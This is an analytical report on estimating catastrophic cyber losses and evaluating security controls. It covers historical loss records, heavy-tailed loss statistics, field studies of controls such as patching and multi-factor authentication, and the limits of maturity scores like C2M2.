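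Events from 1998 to 2004 make up 82% of the total recorded loss, and their figures are the oldest and least reliable. Many of the largest estimates for those years come from the security firm mi2g. Halstead and Righetti report that critics accused mi2g of inflating its numbers to attract attention and customers. Its data imply that damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while a yearly survey of American organisations found 1.6-fold growth. At the survey's growth rate, the 2003 total would have been about $4 billion instead of $120 billion. Johansmeyer considers mi2g credible, partly because other experts attacked it, but that seems a weak reason.

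Johansmeyer's choices also make the decline since 2004 look steeper. Where sources disagreed, the list uses figures at or near the top of the range for five early events (ILOVEYOU, Klez, Nimda, SoBig and MyDoom) and at or near the bottom for MOVEit in 2023 and CrowdStrike in 2024. Johansmeyer had good reasons for the low figures. The high MOVEit estimate assumed a cost of $165 for every stolen record. At that rate, one small reinsurer would have lost nearly 80% of a year's premiums, and insurers told Johansmeyer that the real total was below $1 billion. But the early figures had no comparable check. Losses still decline, but by much less, if we use the lowest estimates for the five early events and the highest for the two recent ones. The early total then falls from $221 billion to about $104 billion, and the recent total rises from $2.7 billion to $21 billion.

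Johansmeyer responds to such doubts by noting that if the figures are inflated, the true losses were even smaller. That is a fair point about the past total, but it doesn't show how often catastrophes happen. Ten events on the list, or about one every three years, cost at least $10 billion each. Only one of them, NotPetya, happened after 2008, a rate of one in 16 years.

### What WannaCry and NotPetya cost

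The best evidence on NotPetya comes from a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues, the only academic estimate with a published method that Halstead and Righetti could find. Crosignani and colleagues added up the losses reported by eight firms outside Ukraine, a total of $1.8 billion. They then compared firms further down the victims' supply chains with similar firms that the attack hadn't affected, and found a further $7.3 billion in lost revenue. Together these losses come to $9.1 billion, or about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars.

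This total may be too high, because rivals may have picked up the lost sales or customers may have bought later. It may also be too low, because it leaves out governments and all Ukrainian companies, and Ukraine had three-quarters of the infections. Halstead and Righetti calculate that correcting for Ukraine's share would bring the total to about $17 billion.

Halstead and Righetti also tried a rougher method, based on the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that NotPetya cost the country 0.5% of its GDP. That is about $1,100 for each of 500,000 infections. Scaling this cost by income per person in each affected country gives a worldwide total of only $2.6 billion. They put more weight on the academic study and settle on about $10 billion. Johansmeyer also uses $10 billion, the White House figure, after discarding a range of $3 billion to $57 billion from researchers at RAND.

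The cost of WannaCry is harder to estimate. Halstead and Righetti got an upper figure of $4 billion by assuming that each of its 230,000 infections cost as much as a NotPetya infection, about $17,000, although WannaCry did less damage to the machines it reached. They got a lower figure of $1 billion by taking one study's estimate of the cost to hospitals in England's National Health Service, £6 million, and scaling it up to the whole world. They say they have little confidence in the lower figure. Britain's health department put the NHS's costs at £92 million, about 15 times as much. If the world economy suffered in proportion to the NHS, global losses would be $4.4 billion based on the £6 million estimate and $68 billion based on the £92 million estimate.

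### A base rate from two worms

Halstead and Righetti count two data-damaging worms since 2009 that cost at least $1 billion each, WannaCry and NotPetya. If the chance of such a worm stayed constant from 2009 to 2025, it was about 13% a year. If WannaCry cost $1 billion and NotPetya $10 billion, the average loss over that period was about $0.7 billion a year, which they describe as on the order of $1 billion.

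Johansmeyer's list gives a similar result for the same period. It has seven events since 2009, including ransomware and data theft as well as worms, and losses from them average about $1.5 billion a year. The full list since 1998 averages $13 billion a year, so starting in 1998 instead of 2009 raises the average almost ninefold.

Two events are also too few to give a precise estimate. If such worms arrive at random, the 95% interval for two in 16 years runs from about 1.5% to 45% a year. The two worms were not independent either. Both used attack code from the Shadow Brokers leak, so it may be more accurate to count them as one event.

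NotPetya accounts for more than 90% of this expected loss, so uncertainty about its cost makes the estimate of catastrophic risk uncertain too. If NotPetya cost $3 billion, no worm since 2009 has exceeded the $10 billion threshold, but if it cost $17 billion, one has, and catastrophic losses averaged about $1 billion a year.

### Disasters that have never happened

No single cyber event has cost $100 billion. The largest on Johansmeyer's list is the SoBig worm of 2003, at $73 billion, and that figure is probably much too high. The absence of a $100 billion event is still some evidence about how likely one is.

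If an event has a yearly probability p, the chance of getting through n years without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving for it gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 27 years and no $100 billion event, the upper limit is 3/27, or about 11% a year.

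This limit is weak because an 11% annual chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $11 billion a year, many times the base rate from the two worms. It would take 300 years without such an event to lower the limit to 1%, the chance of catastrophe in the hypothetical sector used to compare options A and B.

The rule gives an upper limit, not a best guess. One traditional best guess, Laplace's rule of succession, is 1/(n + 2), or 3.4% here. It assumes every probability between 0 and 100% is equally likely before any data come in, which is hard to defend for a disaster of this size. With so little data, the answer depends heavily on the starting assumption.

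Both rules also assume that the annual chance of disaster stayed the same throughout. If only the last five years resemble the present, the upper limit is about 45%. Counting more targets can lower the limit for local failures. If 100 independent utilities each went 27 years without a disaster, that gives 2,700 utility-years, and the limit for each utility drops to about 0.1% a year. But this doesn't work for attacks through software the utilities all share, because one flaw could bring down many of them at once.

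### How heavy the tail is

There are thousands of smaller losses on record, and statisticians try to extrapolate from them to the large ones. The usual tool is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is

P(loss > x) = (m/x)^ζ

for any x above a minimum m. The tail exponent ζ describes how quickly large losses become rare. When ζ is 1, a loss ten times as large is a tenth as likely to be exceeded. Losses between $1 billion and $10 billion then contribute as much to the average as losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, and so on upwards without end. The theoretical average is therefore infinite whenever ζ is 1 or less. No real loss is infinite, of course. In practice it means that the average of past losses never settles down, because sooner or later a new event is large enough to change it.

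Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, estimated this exponent from two commercial databases of financial losses, Advisen and SAS. The losses were certainly lopsided. Among malicious incidents in Advisen, the median loss was $150,000 and the mean was $17.8 million. Their preferred estimates for the tail were:

| Database and cause | Tail exponent | 95% interval | Losses in the tail |
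|---|---|---|---|
| Advisen, malicious | 0.90 | 0.63 to 1.17 | 87 |
| Advisen, negligent | 0.64 | 0.33 to 0.94 | 34 |
| SAS, malicious | 0.97 | 0.64 to 1.29 | 67 |
| SAS, negligent | 1.15 | 0.66 to 1.64 | 43 |

Eling and colleagues conclude that the average is infinite in most cases, but their evidence for monetary losses is weaker than that conclusion implies. Although three of the four exponent estimates are below 1, only one has an interval entirely below 1. The evidence is stronger for the number of records exposed in data breaches, where several exponents were around 0.5 with narrow intervals, but the number of records is a poor guide to economic damage.

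By contrast, Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022) found in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* that losses had a heavy tail but a finite average, which is necessary for insuring them. They studied more than 200,000 complaints to the Gendarmerie Nationale, the French force that polices rural and semi-urban areas.

Differences between the victims probably explain part of the disagreement. The Gendarmerie's complaints come from individuals and companies outside the big cities, and a small business there can't lose more than it has. Advisen draws on regulators' websites, court records and news, which cover more large companies. The SAS database leaves out every loss below $100,000.

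Selective recording can also change the exponent. Suppose the true exponent is 1.1, so the average loss is finite, but each tenfold increase in the size of a loss makes it 1.6 times as likely to be recorded. The recorded losses will then have an exponent of 0.9, and the average will look infinite. This is a serious possibility for Advisen, where only about 5% of incidents have a known financial loss.

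The estimate also depends on where the tail is taken to begin, since only losses above that point count towards it. For accounts affected by negligence in Advisen, one method of choosing the cut-off kept 2,055 incidents and gave an exponent of 0.38, while another kept 27 and gave 0.74. Dacorogna and colleagues chose the cut-off with their own algorithm, so the two studies may differ in method as well as in data.

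Both studies measure losses to individual victims, but comparing catastrophes requires the total loss across all victims of each event. The software company Nuance, for example, lost $90 million to NotPetya, which is under 1% of that attack's total. A simple Pareto fit to Johansmeyer's seven events since 2009 gives an exponent of about 1.0, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 1.9. Because the average loss is finite only if the exponent is above 1, the data on whole events can't show whether the average is finite.

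The average loss can depend mostly on the largest possible loss. The table shows the average loss for events that cost at least $1 billion, assuming no loss can exceed the stated maximum.

| Largest possible loss | Average if ζ = 0.8 | Average if ζ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $6.2 billion | $3.6 billion |
| $1 trillion | $12.0 billion | $4.5 billion |
| No limit | Infinite | $6.0 billion |

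With an exponent of 0.8, raising the maximum loss from $100 billion to $1 trillion nearly doubles the average loss, although only about one event in 50 would cost more than $100 billion. If larger losses can occur but analysts count them at the maximum, as an insurer with a payout limit would, the average is $8.6 billion with the lower maximum and $15.9 billion with the higher one. Every version of the estimate depends on a maximum that no one has observed.

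The assumed maximum loss can also change which hardening option is better. Suppose the exponent is 0.8 and one option prevents a fifth of all these events, whatever their size. Another prevents none but stops any event from costing more than $100 billion, perhaps by dividing up networks. If the largest possible loss is already $100 billion, prevention saves $1.2 billion per event and containment saves nothing. If losses can reach $1 trillion, prevention saves $2.4 billion per event and containment saves $3.8 billion.

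### What the record leaves out

Eling and colleagues cite evidence that listed companies may withhold information on severe incidents, and they tested whether such withholding distorts the Advisen data. American states introduced laws requiring organisations to disclose breaches of personal data, and did so at different times. If victims had been reporting selectively, the mix of losses and victims should have changed when disclosure became compulsory. Eling and colleagues compared the six months before and after each law and found no clear change. This is reassuring about data breaches, but the laws don't cover an intruder who sits undetected in a power company's control system.

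Incidents are also recorded late. Victims in the Advisen database took 182 days on average to notice an incident, and it took another 836 days for the incident to be added. After correcting for the delay, Eling and colleagues found that the number of malicious incidents had grown exponentially for two decades, with no significant change in the cost of each. If that pattern holds for the largest events, twice as many incidents would mean about twice the yearly chance of a catastrophe. But large events became rarer after 2004 in Johansmeyer's list, so either the pattern doesn't hold for them or there have been fewer by luck.

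Luck helped limit the damage from WannaCry. The worm looked up a nonsense web address and stopped encrypting files if it got an answer. A researcher noticed this and registered the address about seven hours into the attack. By then infections had been doubling roughly every 1.2 hours, according to Halstead and Righetti, who think a worst-case version could have cost on the order of $100 billion. If there was even a 10% chance of that outcome at the start, the expected loss was above $10 billion, several times the actual loss, which is all that a loss record includes.

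Conficker, a 2008 worm, shows how hard it can be to classify near misses. It infected around 10 million computers, but its Ukrainian makers never used it for a significant attack because they feared prosecution. Halstead and Righetti therefore don't count it as a data-damaging worm, but Johansmeyer lists it as a $15.9 billion loss, more than NotPetya.

The attackers and their targets have changed too. Until about 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected huge numbers of computers. Better security stopped most of this, and states were behind both worms of 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya. Security has improved further since then, and Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 users infected by WannaCry, so the old record may overstate today's risk. But both 2017 worms relied on leaked attack code. Halstead and Righetti think the main obstacle to a new worm is writing such code,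 and they report that AI models became dramatically better at it in 2026. A base rate from years when most attackers had to wait for a leak is a poor guide to the risk once they can write the code with AI.

Past losses are also a better guide to accidents than to attacks. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, which considers financial firms whose AI agents all depend on the same underlying model, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) treat a bad software update as a random shock, whereas an intentional attack "turns every parameter of nature into an attacker's choice". An attacker can wait for a heatwave or a financial panic, and can hit several targets on the same day. Past outages mostly came at random times and one at a time, so they may understate what a planned attack would cost.

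The attackers most capable of causing a catastrophe may also have the least reason to leave evidence beforehand. A criminal gang earns money by attacking often, so its abilities show up in the loss data, whereas a military unit with access to a power grid reveals that access by using it. Halstead and Righetti judge it almost certain that the best-resourced states could already build a data-damaging worm, yet they attribute only one of the two such worms since 2009 to such a state. The low base rate seems to reflect restraint more than inability, and restraint could end suddenly in a war. A long run of quiet years would be expected whether no state could carry out a systemic attack or several could but did not yet have a reason to.

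## Field studies of which security measures work

Past losses give a rough idea of how often disasters happen with existing defences. To compare hardening options, an analyst also needs to know how much each one lowers the risk. Most direct evidence on this comes from field studies, which compare organisations that have a security control (a single protective measure) with organisations that don't.

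Estimates made without field data tend to overstate how well a control works. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) describes a test of Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme of basic controls. Researchers invented four companies and drew 200 real vulnerabilities at random. The scheme's controls fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of the 137 that could have affected at least one company. But the researchers assumed that companies install patches promptly, which many don't. Attackers also don't choose vulnerabilities at random, and only about 5% of known vulnerabilities are ever used in a real attack.

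### What 18 studies found

Woods and Seymour searched academic and industry research for studies that used data from real systems facing real attackers, examined particular controls, and measured an outcome that matters to the whole organisation, such as an insurance claim. They dropped studies from before 2017 and kept 18, 11 from industry and seven from universities. From these they extracted 128 coefficients, each describing how one control or practice was related to an outcome. The studies' measures differed too much to average, so Woods and Seymour grouped similar controls and looked for those that repeatedly ranked near the top across studies.

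Reducing the attack surface came first, which means removing points where an outsider can try to get in, for example by closing unneeded network ports or switching off risky services. Patching quickly came second. In one insurer's data, customers with a single unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to make a claim, and those using software that its vendor no longer supported had 3.69 times the odds of making one.

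Some of an organization's attack surface comes from its size and can't be removed. Among web-hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains each one managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks. Dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

Woods and Seymour both list the cyber insurer Coalition as an affiliation, and Woods also lists the University of Edinburgh. Coalition's own claims report is one of the 18 studies and the source of the two patching figures above. These ties are a reason for some caution, but the ranking doesn't obviously benefit an insurer or a software vendor. Most of the top-ranked measures are routine tasks that a company's own IT staff can do by following public advice. Insurers gain when customers patch, but they would gain just as much from any equally effective control.

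The review also gives a reason to doubt simple mandates. Woods and Seymour conclude that how well an organisation runs a control seems to matter more than whether it has one. They argue that a deadline for installing every patch would waste effort on the many flaws that attackers never use. They prefer support such as CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers are already using.

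### Insurance claims and a ratio of 5.58

*Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, matched organisations' answers to a security questionnaire with American claims from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, the study divided the probability of a claim among firms without the control by the probability among firms with it. The highest ratio, 5.58, was for tools that automatically enforce secure settings across a network. Marsh calls this hardening, a term that usually covers much more.

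The 5.58 is a ratio of probabilities, though some accounts treat such figures as odds ratios. Marsh reports that 96% of firms had these tools and that 9.6% of all firms had an incident that year. If both figures describe the same firms, the probability of an incident was about 8% with the tools and 45% without them, which gives an odds ratio of about 9, well above 5.58.

The same arithmetic for two other controls shows how much adoption matters:

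| Control | Ratio | Firms that had it | Yearly probability with it | Yearly probability without it | Overall rate if all firms had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic enforcement of settings | 5.58 | 96% | 8.1% | 45.3% | 8.1% |
| Tight limits on administrator rights | 2.92 | 35% | 4.3% | 12.5% | 4.3% |
| Patching high-severity flaws within 7 days | 2.19 | 24% | 5.0% | 11.0% | 5.0% |

If the ratios were purely causal, the settings tools would help each new adopter most, but so few firms lack them that the overall rate could fall only from 9.6% to 8.1%. Fast patching would help each adopter much less but could still nearly halve the overall rate. A funder would need to know both how effective a control is and which firms lack it.

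The ratios are almost certainly not purely causal. Firms in the 4% without automatic enforcement probably differ from the others in many ways, and Marsh tested each control alone, without adjusting for the firm's other controls. The 4% is also a small group. In a sample of 500 firms, it would be 20, about nine of them with an incident. Patching high-severity flaws within a week had a ratio of 2.19, but patching critical flaws within a week, which should matter more, had a ratio of only 1.57. Perhaps firms that patch even the less urgent flaws within a week are better run.

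Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) gives a quite different ranking from the one Marsh published two years earlier. Endpoint detection and response, software that watches individual computers for signs of an intruder, now comes first, followed by monitoring, staff training and incident response planning. The settings tools are no longer in the top four. The reported effects are also much smaller. Firms that regularly rehearse their response to a breach are 13% less likely to have a material incident, a ratio of about 1.15. Each additional 25% of workstations and laptops covered by endpoint detection goes with a 10% lower chance of a breach.

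The change may come more from the questions asked than from the controls. According to Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025), 91% of organisations had endpoint detection by 2025, up from 82%, and nearly all had adopted multi-factor authentication. Once nearly every firm has a control, comparing them with the few that don't is less informative, so Marsh now looks more at how fully firms deploy each one. The result for incident response planning is hard to interpret, because a plan for after a break-in can't prevent it. Marsh thinks rehearsals expose weaknesses that firms then fix, but careful firms may also rehearse more and suffer fewer break-ins for other reasons.

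Marsh has a commercial interest in these results. It sells insurance broking and security advice, and had already recommended 12 key controls to its clients, including all those it tested in 2023. It also planned to use the 2023 results in a product, the Cyber Attritional Loss Model. Insurers use "attritional" to describe frequent, smaller losses.

### The puzzle of multi-factor authentication

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone. Woods and Seymour cite a Microsoft study in which multi-factor authentication cut the risk of compromise for individual accounts by 99%. A Google study found that prompts on a user's own device stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. But multi-factor authentication came last of the 11 controls tested in Marsh's 2023 data. Its ratio of 1.44 means firms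 with it were only 31% less likely to have an incident.

The 1.44 ratio applies to firms that answered yes to all three of Marsh's questions about multifactor authentication. For the individual questions, the ratio was 1.25 for requiring it for remote logins, 0.85 for administrators, and 0.84 for the most sensitive systems. Taken literally, the last two ratios mean that firms with either protection had more incidents than firms without it.

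Woods and Seymour suggest that some of the benefit disappears when an organisation adopts the control unevenly. Suppose a firm protects 950 of its 1,000 accounts. If attackers choose accounts at random, 99% protection on those 950 still prevents about 94% of successful break-ins, but it may prevent very few if attackers search for the 50 unprotected accounts. NetDiligence's *Ransomware Advisory Board* (2026), which collects observations from forensics firms and law enforcement, supports this explanation. It describes attackers routinely getting past weak versions of the control, especially where text-message codes or old login methods remain available.

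The attackers may also differ, since Marsh's clients include large companies, which probably face more capable criminals than the average email user. Google found text-message codes less effective against targeted attacks, and a determined criminal can receive the codes by taking over the victim's phone number.

Confounding, in which some other difference between the firms produces the result, could also be the explanation. In ransomware cases cited by Woods and Seymour, victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom 69% of the time and victims without it 81% of the time, although a login check doesn't help a firm recover its files. The likely reason is that firms with the control were better run in general. This kind of confounding would make the control look better than it is, so it can't explain Marsh's low figure. Confounding in the other direction could explain it, if the firms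 most likely to be attacked were also the most likely to adopt the control.

Another, simpler explanation is that Microsoft counted hijacked accounts, while Marsh counted incidents of every kind, including some that began with an unpatched server or a supplier. If stolen logins started only 31% of incidents, a control that stopped nearly all of those incidents would have roughly the effect Marsh found. Both results could then be right, but neither would be a good estimate of the other. Microsoft and Google were also evaluating their own products, and companies seldom publish studies that show their products failing.

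### Why well-protected firms can look worse

Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK*, set out a causal model that explains many of these odd results. Its four parts, as summarised by von Skarczinski, Dreissigacker and Teuteberg (2022) in *More Security, less Harm?*, are threat, exposure, security and harm. Threat is pressure from attackers, and no harm occurs without it. Exposure is the number of ways into a firm and how much there is to damage, and it amplifies the effect of threat on harm. Security reduces that effect. A study that relates security to harm without accounting for threat and exposure can give the wrong answer, and Woods and Böhme show that such studies can link more spending or more updating to more compromise.

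In a hypothetical example, attackers often target 1,000 firms and rarely target another 1,000. A security control halves the risk for any firm that uses it, but the frequently targeted firms are much more likely to buy it.

| | Incidents among firms with the control | Incidents among firms without it |
|---|---|---|
| Often attacked | 180 of 900 (20%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Rarely attacked | 5 of 100 (5%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
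| All firms | 185 of 1,000 (18.5%) | 130 of 1,000 (13%) |

The control halves the risk in both groups, yet firms that have it have over 40% more incidents overall. Banks may be a real example of this. Woods and Seymour note that attackers target financial firms more, so these firms have many incidents despite investing in the best controls.

Timing causes the same illusion, since many firms buy protection after an attack. Research on American hospitals, which Gandal, Moore and colleagues review in the Israeli study below, found more breaches at hospitals that invested more in security. Another study separated hospitals that invested before a breach from those that invested after one, and found fewer subsequent breaches in the first group.

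Better monitoring can also make a firm look worse, because it finds incidents that other firms miss. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) raises this problem in a comparison of 15 organisations, where those with better logging recorded more incidents for the same true exposure.

Adjusting for all this requires data that few researchers have. Von Skarczinski and colleagues used a survey of 5,000 German firms, but only 493 gave complete answers about the direct costs of their worst incident. The researchers had no separate measure of threat and had to assume that characteristics such as a firm's size captured it. Because all 493 firms had already suffered a loss, comparing them also can't show how many incidents security prevented.

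### An attempt to identify cause

The most ambitious attempt to solve these problems is *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, which uses an official survey of Israeli businesses from 2020 and 2021. It analyses 993 firms that knew of security guidance the government had issued in June 2017. The survey asked which of 20 precautions each firm used and whether it had handled a cyberattack in the past 12 months. The average firm used 15 precautions, and 46% of firms had handled an attack.

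In a plain regression, each additional precaution was associated with a 2.3 percentage point higher chance of an incident, even after adjusting for size, industry and internet use. Plain regressions usually show this misleading association.

Gandal and colleagues then used an instrumental variable, a factor that changes how many precautions a firm takes but affects incidents in no other way. Their instrument was whether a firm said it had fully implemented the 2017 guidance, published long before the period in which they counted incidents. The 384 firms that said they had used 15.8 precautions on average, and 42% had an incident. The other 609 firms used 14.7 on average, and 49% had an incident. Dividing the 7-percentage-point difference in incidents by the 1.1 additional precautions gives a reduction of about 6 points per precaution. Adjusting for other firm characteristics lowered the estimate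 to 4.7 points.

For large, high-revenue firms that sold online and used cloud services, using 18 precautions instead of 13 lowered the estimated chance of an incident from 81% to 58%. Adopting all six basic precautions lowered it from 80% to 42%. These were strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, supported software and encryption.

These effects are large but imprecisely estimated. The p-value was 0.09, and the 95% interval for the six basic precautions runs from a reduction of about 81 points to an increase of about 5. The instrument is also questionable. Gandal and colleagues interpret full implementation as a sign of vigilance and assume that vigilance prevents incidents only by leading firms to adopt more precautions. But a vigilant firm may also run the same precautions better, which a yes-or-no question doesn't measure. The estimated effect of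 the precautions would then include some of the benefit of careful management. Gandal and colleagues worry instead that some firms may have followed the guidance because they had been attacked, which would make the precautions look less effective than they are.

Incidents are also a weak measure of harm. An "incident" could be a failed attempt that the security team had to deal with, and only about 10% of firms with incidents reported any harm. Gandal and colleagues therefore couldn't estimate the effect on losses or the effect of any single precaution.

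### Experiments and rule changes

A controlled experiment could avoid the problem of firms choosing their own protection. *Control effectiveness*, a 2021 Oxford study by Erola, Axon and colleagues, used a capture-the-flag exercise, in which players try to break into a system and retrieve hidden markers. Researchers can change one control while keeping the rest of the system the same, then see whether it stops the players, slows them down or sends them along another route. The method is limited because players have only hours or days, do not fear arrest and attack a network much smaller than a real company's.

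Professional opinion is a poor substitute for field studies. *Practitioners' Views on Cybersecurity Control Adoption and Effectiveness* (Axon, Erola and colleagues, 2021) reports the same group's survey of 30 security practitioners. Most participants rated every one of 20 standard controls effective or very effective. When asked to name up to three as the most effective, they gave no control more than seven votes.

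Rule changes could provide natural experiments. If a regulator imposed a patching deadline on some utilities and left similar ones alone, researchers could compare how losses changed in the two groups. This would remove most of the bias from careful firms choosing to patch sooner. The comparison would be even more useful if the regulator recorded actual patching times, because firms can miss deadlines.

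Recent work has made little progress in this direction. *Toward an Empirical Probabilistic Risk Manifestation Model of Organizational Cybersecurity in SMEs* (2026) traces how weaknesses in small firms lead to attacks, and finds that exposed assets are the main link between the two for seven of eight security functions. This is consistent with Woods and Seymour's review, which ranks attack surface highly. But the estimates come from coded security assessments rather than from changes in firms' defences, so they describe a plausible route to harm without measuring how much harm closing it would prevent.

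Better data would help, but firms are reluctant to share theirs. In *Mind the Gap*, Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues propose using cryptographic methods to calculate combined figures for a group of firms without revealing any one firm's incidents or losses. Pooling data this way would give researchers more cases, but they would still have to work out why some firms had better security than others.

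### From routine attacks to catastrophic ones

Nearly all the outcomes in these studies are routine: insurance claims, infected devices and hijacked accounts. Criminals looking for easy targets probably cause most of them. A control that halves such incidents may have a very different effect on catastrophic risk.

Suppose a control lowers the chance that one attempted break-in succeeds from 10% to 5%, and that attempts are independent of each other.

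| Attacker | Chance of success before | Chance after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal who tries once and moves on | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| State that tries 50 times | 99.5% | 92.3% | 7% |
| Attacker who must break into three sites, with one try at each | 0.1% | 0.0125% | 87.5% |

The control barely hinders the persistent state, because the state needs only one success in 50. It hinders an attacker who needs three successes far more, so a power grid that fails only when several control centres fail could benefit more than we would estimate from the claims data. That advantage shrinks if all three centres run the same software and a single flaw gives access to all of them.

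How much patching limits a worm depends on how contagious the worm is. If each infected computer infects 1.8 others on average, a standard epidemic model predicts that the worm will reach about 73% of vulnerable machines. Patching a random half of them beforehand lowers the 1.8 to 0.9, and the outbreak dies out after few infections. If each computer infects ten others, patching half still leaves a rate of five, and the worm reaches nearly every unpatched machine, so patching prevents only about half of the infections. Patches that firms install after the worm appears may come too late, since WannaCry's infections doubled in little more than an hour.

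The benefit of fast patching also depends on how many attacks use flaws that already have a patch. If such attacks make up 80% of routine attacks but only 20% of catastrophic ones, and fast patching stops half of them, it prevents 40% of routine attacks and 10% of catastrophic ones. Those shares are invented, but well-resourced attackers can probably find unknown flaws more often than ordinary criminals. Reducing the attack surface seems more likely to keep its value against them, because an outsider can't directly attack a service that is no longer reachable, whether or not its flaws are known.

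Some controls could lower routine risk while raising catastrophic risk. Woods and Seymour report one insurer's finding that 0.19% of firms running Microsoft's email software on their own servers made a claim, compared with 0.14% of those using Microsoft's cloud email and 0.07% of those using Google's. Moving to the cloud looks sensible for each firm, but it makes thousands of firms depend on the same provider, so a serious failure there would hit all of them at once. Endpoint detection led Marsh's 2025 ranking, but it has a similar weakness. The 2024 CrowdStrike outage began with a faulty update to this type of software. NetDiligence also reports that attackers increasingly disable these tools early in an attack.

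Even when the attackers are ordinary criminals, comparing protected firms with unprotected ones can exaggerate the benefit to society, because attacks shift from protected firms to unprotected ones, lowering losses at the former and raising them at the latter.

Field evidence is scarcest for measures that limit damage. Marsh's 2023 study deliberately covered controls that affect how often incidents happen and left out backups, response planning and supplier risk. Woods and Seymour cite one study of ransomware victims in which having backups made no clear difference to whether a victim paid the ransom, but 65% of those able to recover paid, compared with 84% of those who could not. For a catastrophe, a tested ability to restore systems may be worth much more than backups that a firm has only reported on a questionnaire.

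Evidence is particularly thin for power and water systems. Marsh's industry comparison covers manufacturing, education, retail and professional services, while the Israeli researchers put electricity and water companies in one category with mining, manufacturing and communications. Neither study estimates what a utility gains by separating its plant network from its office network or by practising manual operation. For those measures, an analyst can use field studies to estimate how often an intruder gets into the office network, but needs other evidence to estimate the chance that the intruder reaches the plant equipment and the damage that follows.

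## Why maturity scores do not measure risk reduction

Ranking hardening options by how much each one raises a company's maturity score per dollar can give badly wrong results, even when every score is assessed honestly. A maturity score grades how complete and well established an organisation's security practices are. A funder with nothing better might use it for power and water companies, because they often have a score and field studies offer little evidence on them.

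### How C2M2 grades a company

The Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model, or C2M2, is a free grading tool that the US government developed with electricity, oil and gas companies and first released in 2012. In the current version, the Department of Energy (2022) lists 356 practices in ten domains, such as controlling access, responding to incidents and managing suppliers. Each domain gets its own maturity indicator level, from 0 to 3.

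The practices become more thorough at each level. In the domain covering equipment and data, a company at level 1 has some kind of list of the machines its service depends on. At level 2, the list also includes machines that an attacker could exploit, and the machines are ranked by importance. At level 3, the list is complete and kept up to date. Higher levels also require management practices, such as written procedures at level 2 and checks at level 3 on whether the activities work.

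The company's own staff grade its practices in a workshop that can take as little as a day. They agree on whether each practice is fully, largely, partially or not implemented. "Fully" and "largely" both count as done. A domain reaches a level only when every practice at that level and below is done.

The department doesn't present the result as a measure of risk. It advises companies to weigh the cost of each level against its benefits, warns that aiming for level 3 everywhere may not be optimal, and says the model isn't meant for regulation.

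Other schemes differ mainly in what they grade and who checks the answers. The Cybersecurity Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, has four tiers, from "Partial" to "Adaptive", for how rigorously an organisation manages cyber risk. Britain's Cyber Assessment Framework grades a system by whether it achieves a set of security outcomes. Under the GovAssure scheme, government departments assess their own critical systems against a target profile from that framework, and an independent reviewer checks the result (GovAssure, *Independent Assurance Review Report*, 2026). CMMC, which the US military applies to its contractors, has three levels tied to eligibility for contracts.

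### Levels are not units

C2M2 levels are ranked, but the steps between them are not a fixed size. In the equipment and data domain, level 1 requires five practices, level 2 another 18 and level 3 another 13. A company that performs 35 of the 36 but lacks one from level 1 scores 0, the same as a company that performs none. Adding the missing practice would raise its score from 0 to 3, perhaps for a few thousand dollars. The number of levels a company gains per dollar can therefore depend mostly on how close it already was to the next level.

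Averages have a related problem. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 are only labels, and either 1, 2 and 4 or 1, 3 and 4 would keep the levels in the same order. Suppose company P is at the lowest of these levels in one domain and the highest in another, while company Q is at the middle level in both.

| | Average with labels 1, 2, 3 | With labels 1, 2, 4 | With labels 1, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company P | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
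| Company Q | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The companies tie, P leads or Q leads, depending on a choice of labels that has nothing to do with security.

C2M2 avoids this by reporting each domain separately, but the inspectors general who evaluate US federal agencies every year use averages. The guidance in CISA's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025) has five levels and treats level 4 as effective security. Evaluators used it again for 2026, according to Treasury OIG's *FY26 Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council FISMA Evaluation Report* (2026). In one hypothetical example from the guidance, an agency averages 4.0 for protecting its systems, 3.0 for detecting intruders and 2.0 for governance, and gets 3.3 overall. Raising protection from 4 to 5 would raise the overall score as much as raising detection from 3 to 4. If intruders are getting in and staying unnoticed for months, the second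 improvement is probably worth far more. The averages matter less because the guidance leaves the final rating to the inspector, who rates this agency "not effective".

Weights can also change how agencies rank. In a pilot scheme, "foundational" practices such as keeping an inventory count double. An agency at level 4 on those and level 2 on the rest would score 3.33, while an agency with the reverse pattern would score 2.67. With equal weights, both would score 3. Officials chose the foundational practices by judging which ones matter most and which ones others depend on. That may be sensible management, but it doesn't show that practices with double the weight reduce losses twice as much.

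### Grading your own work

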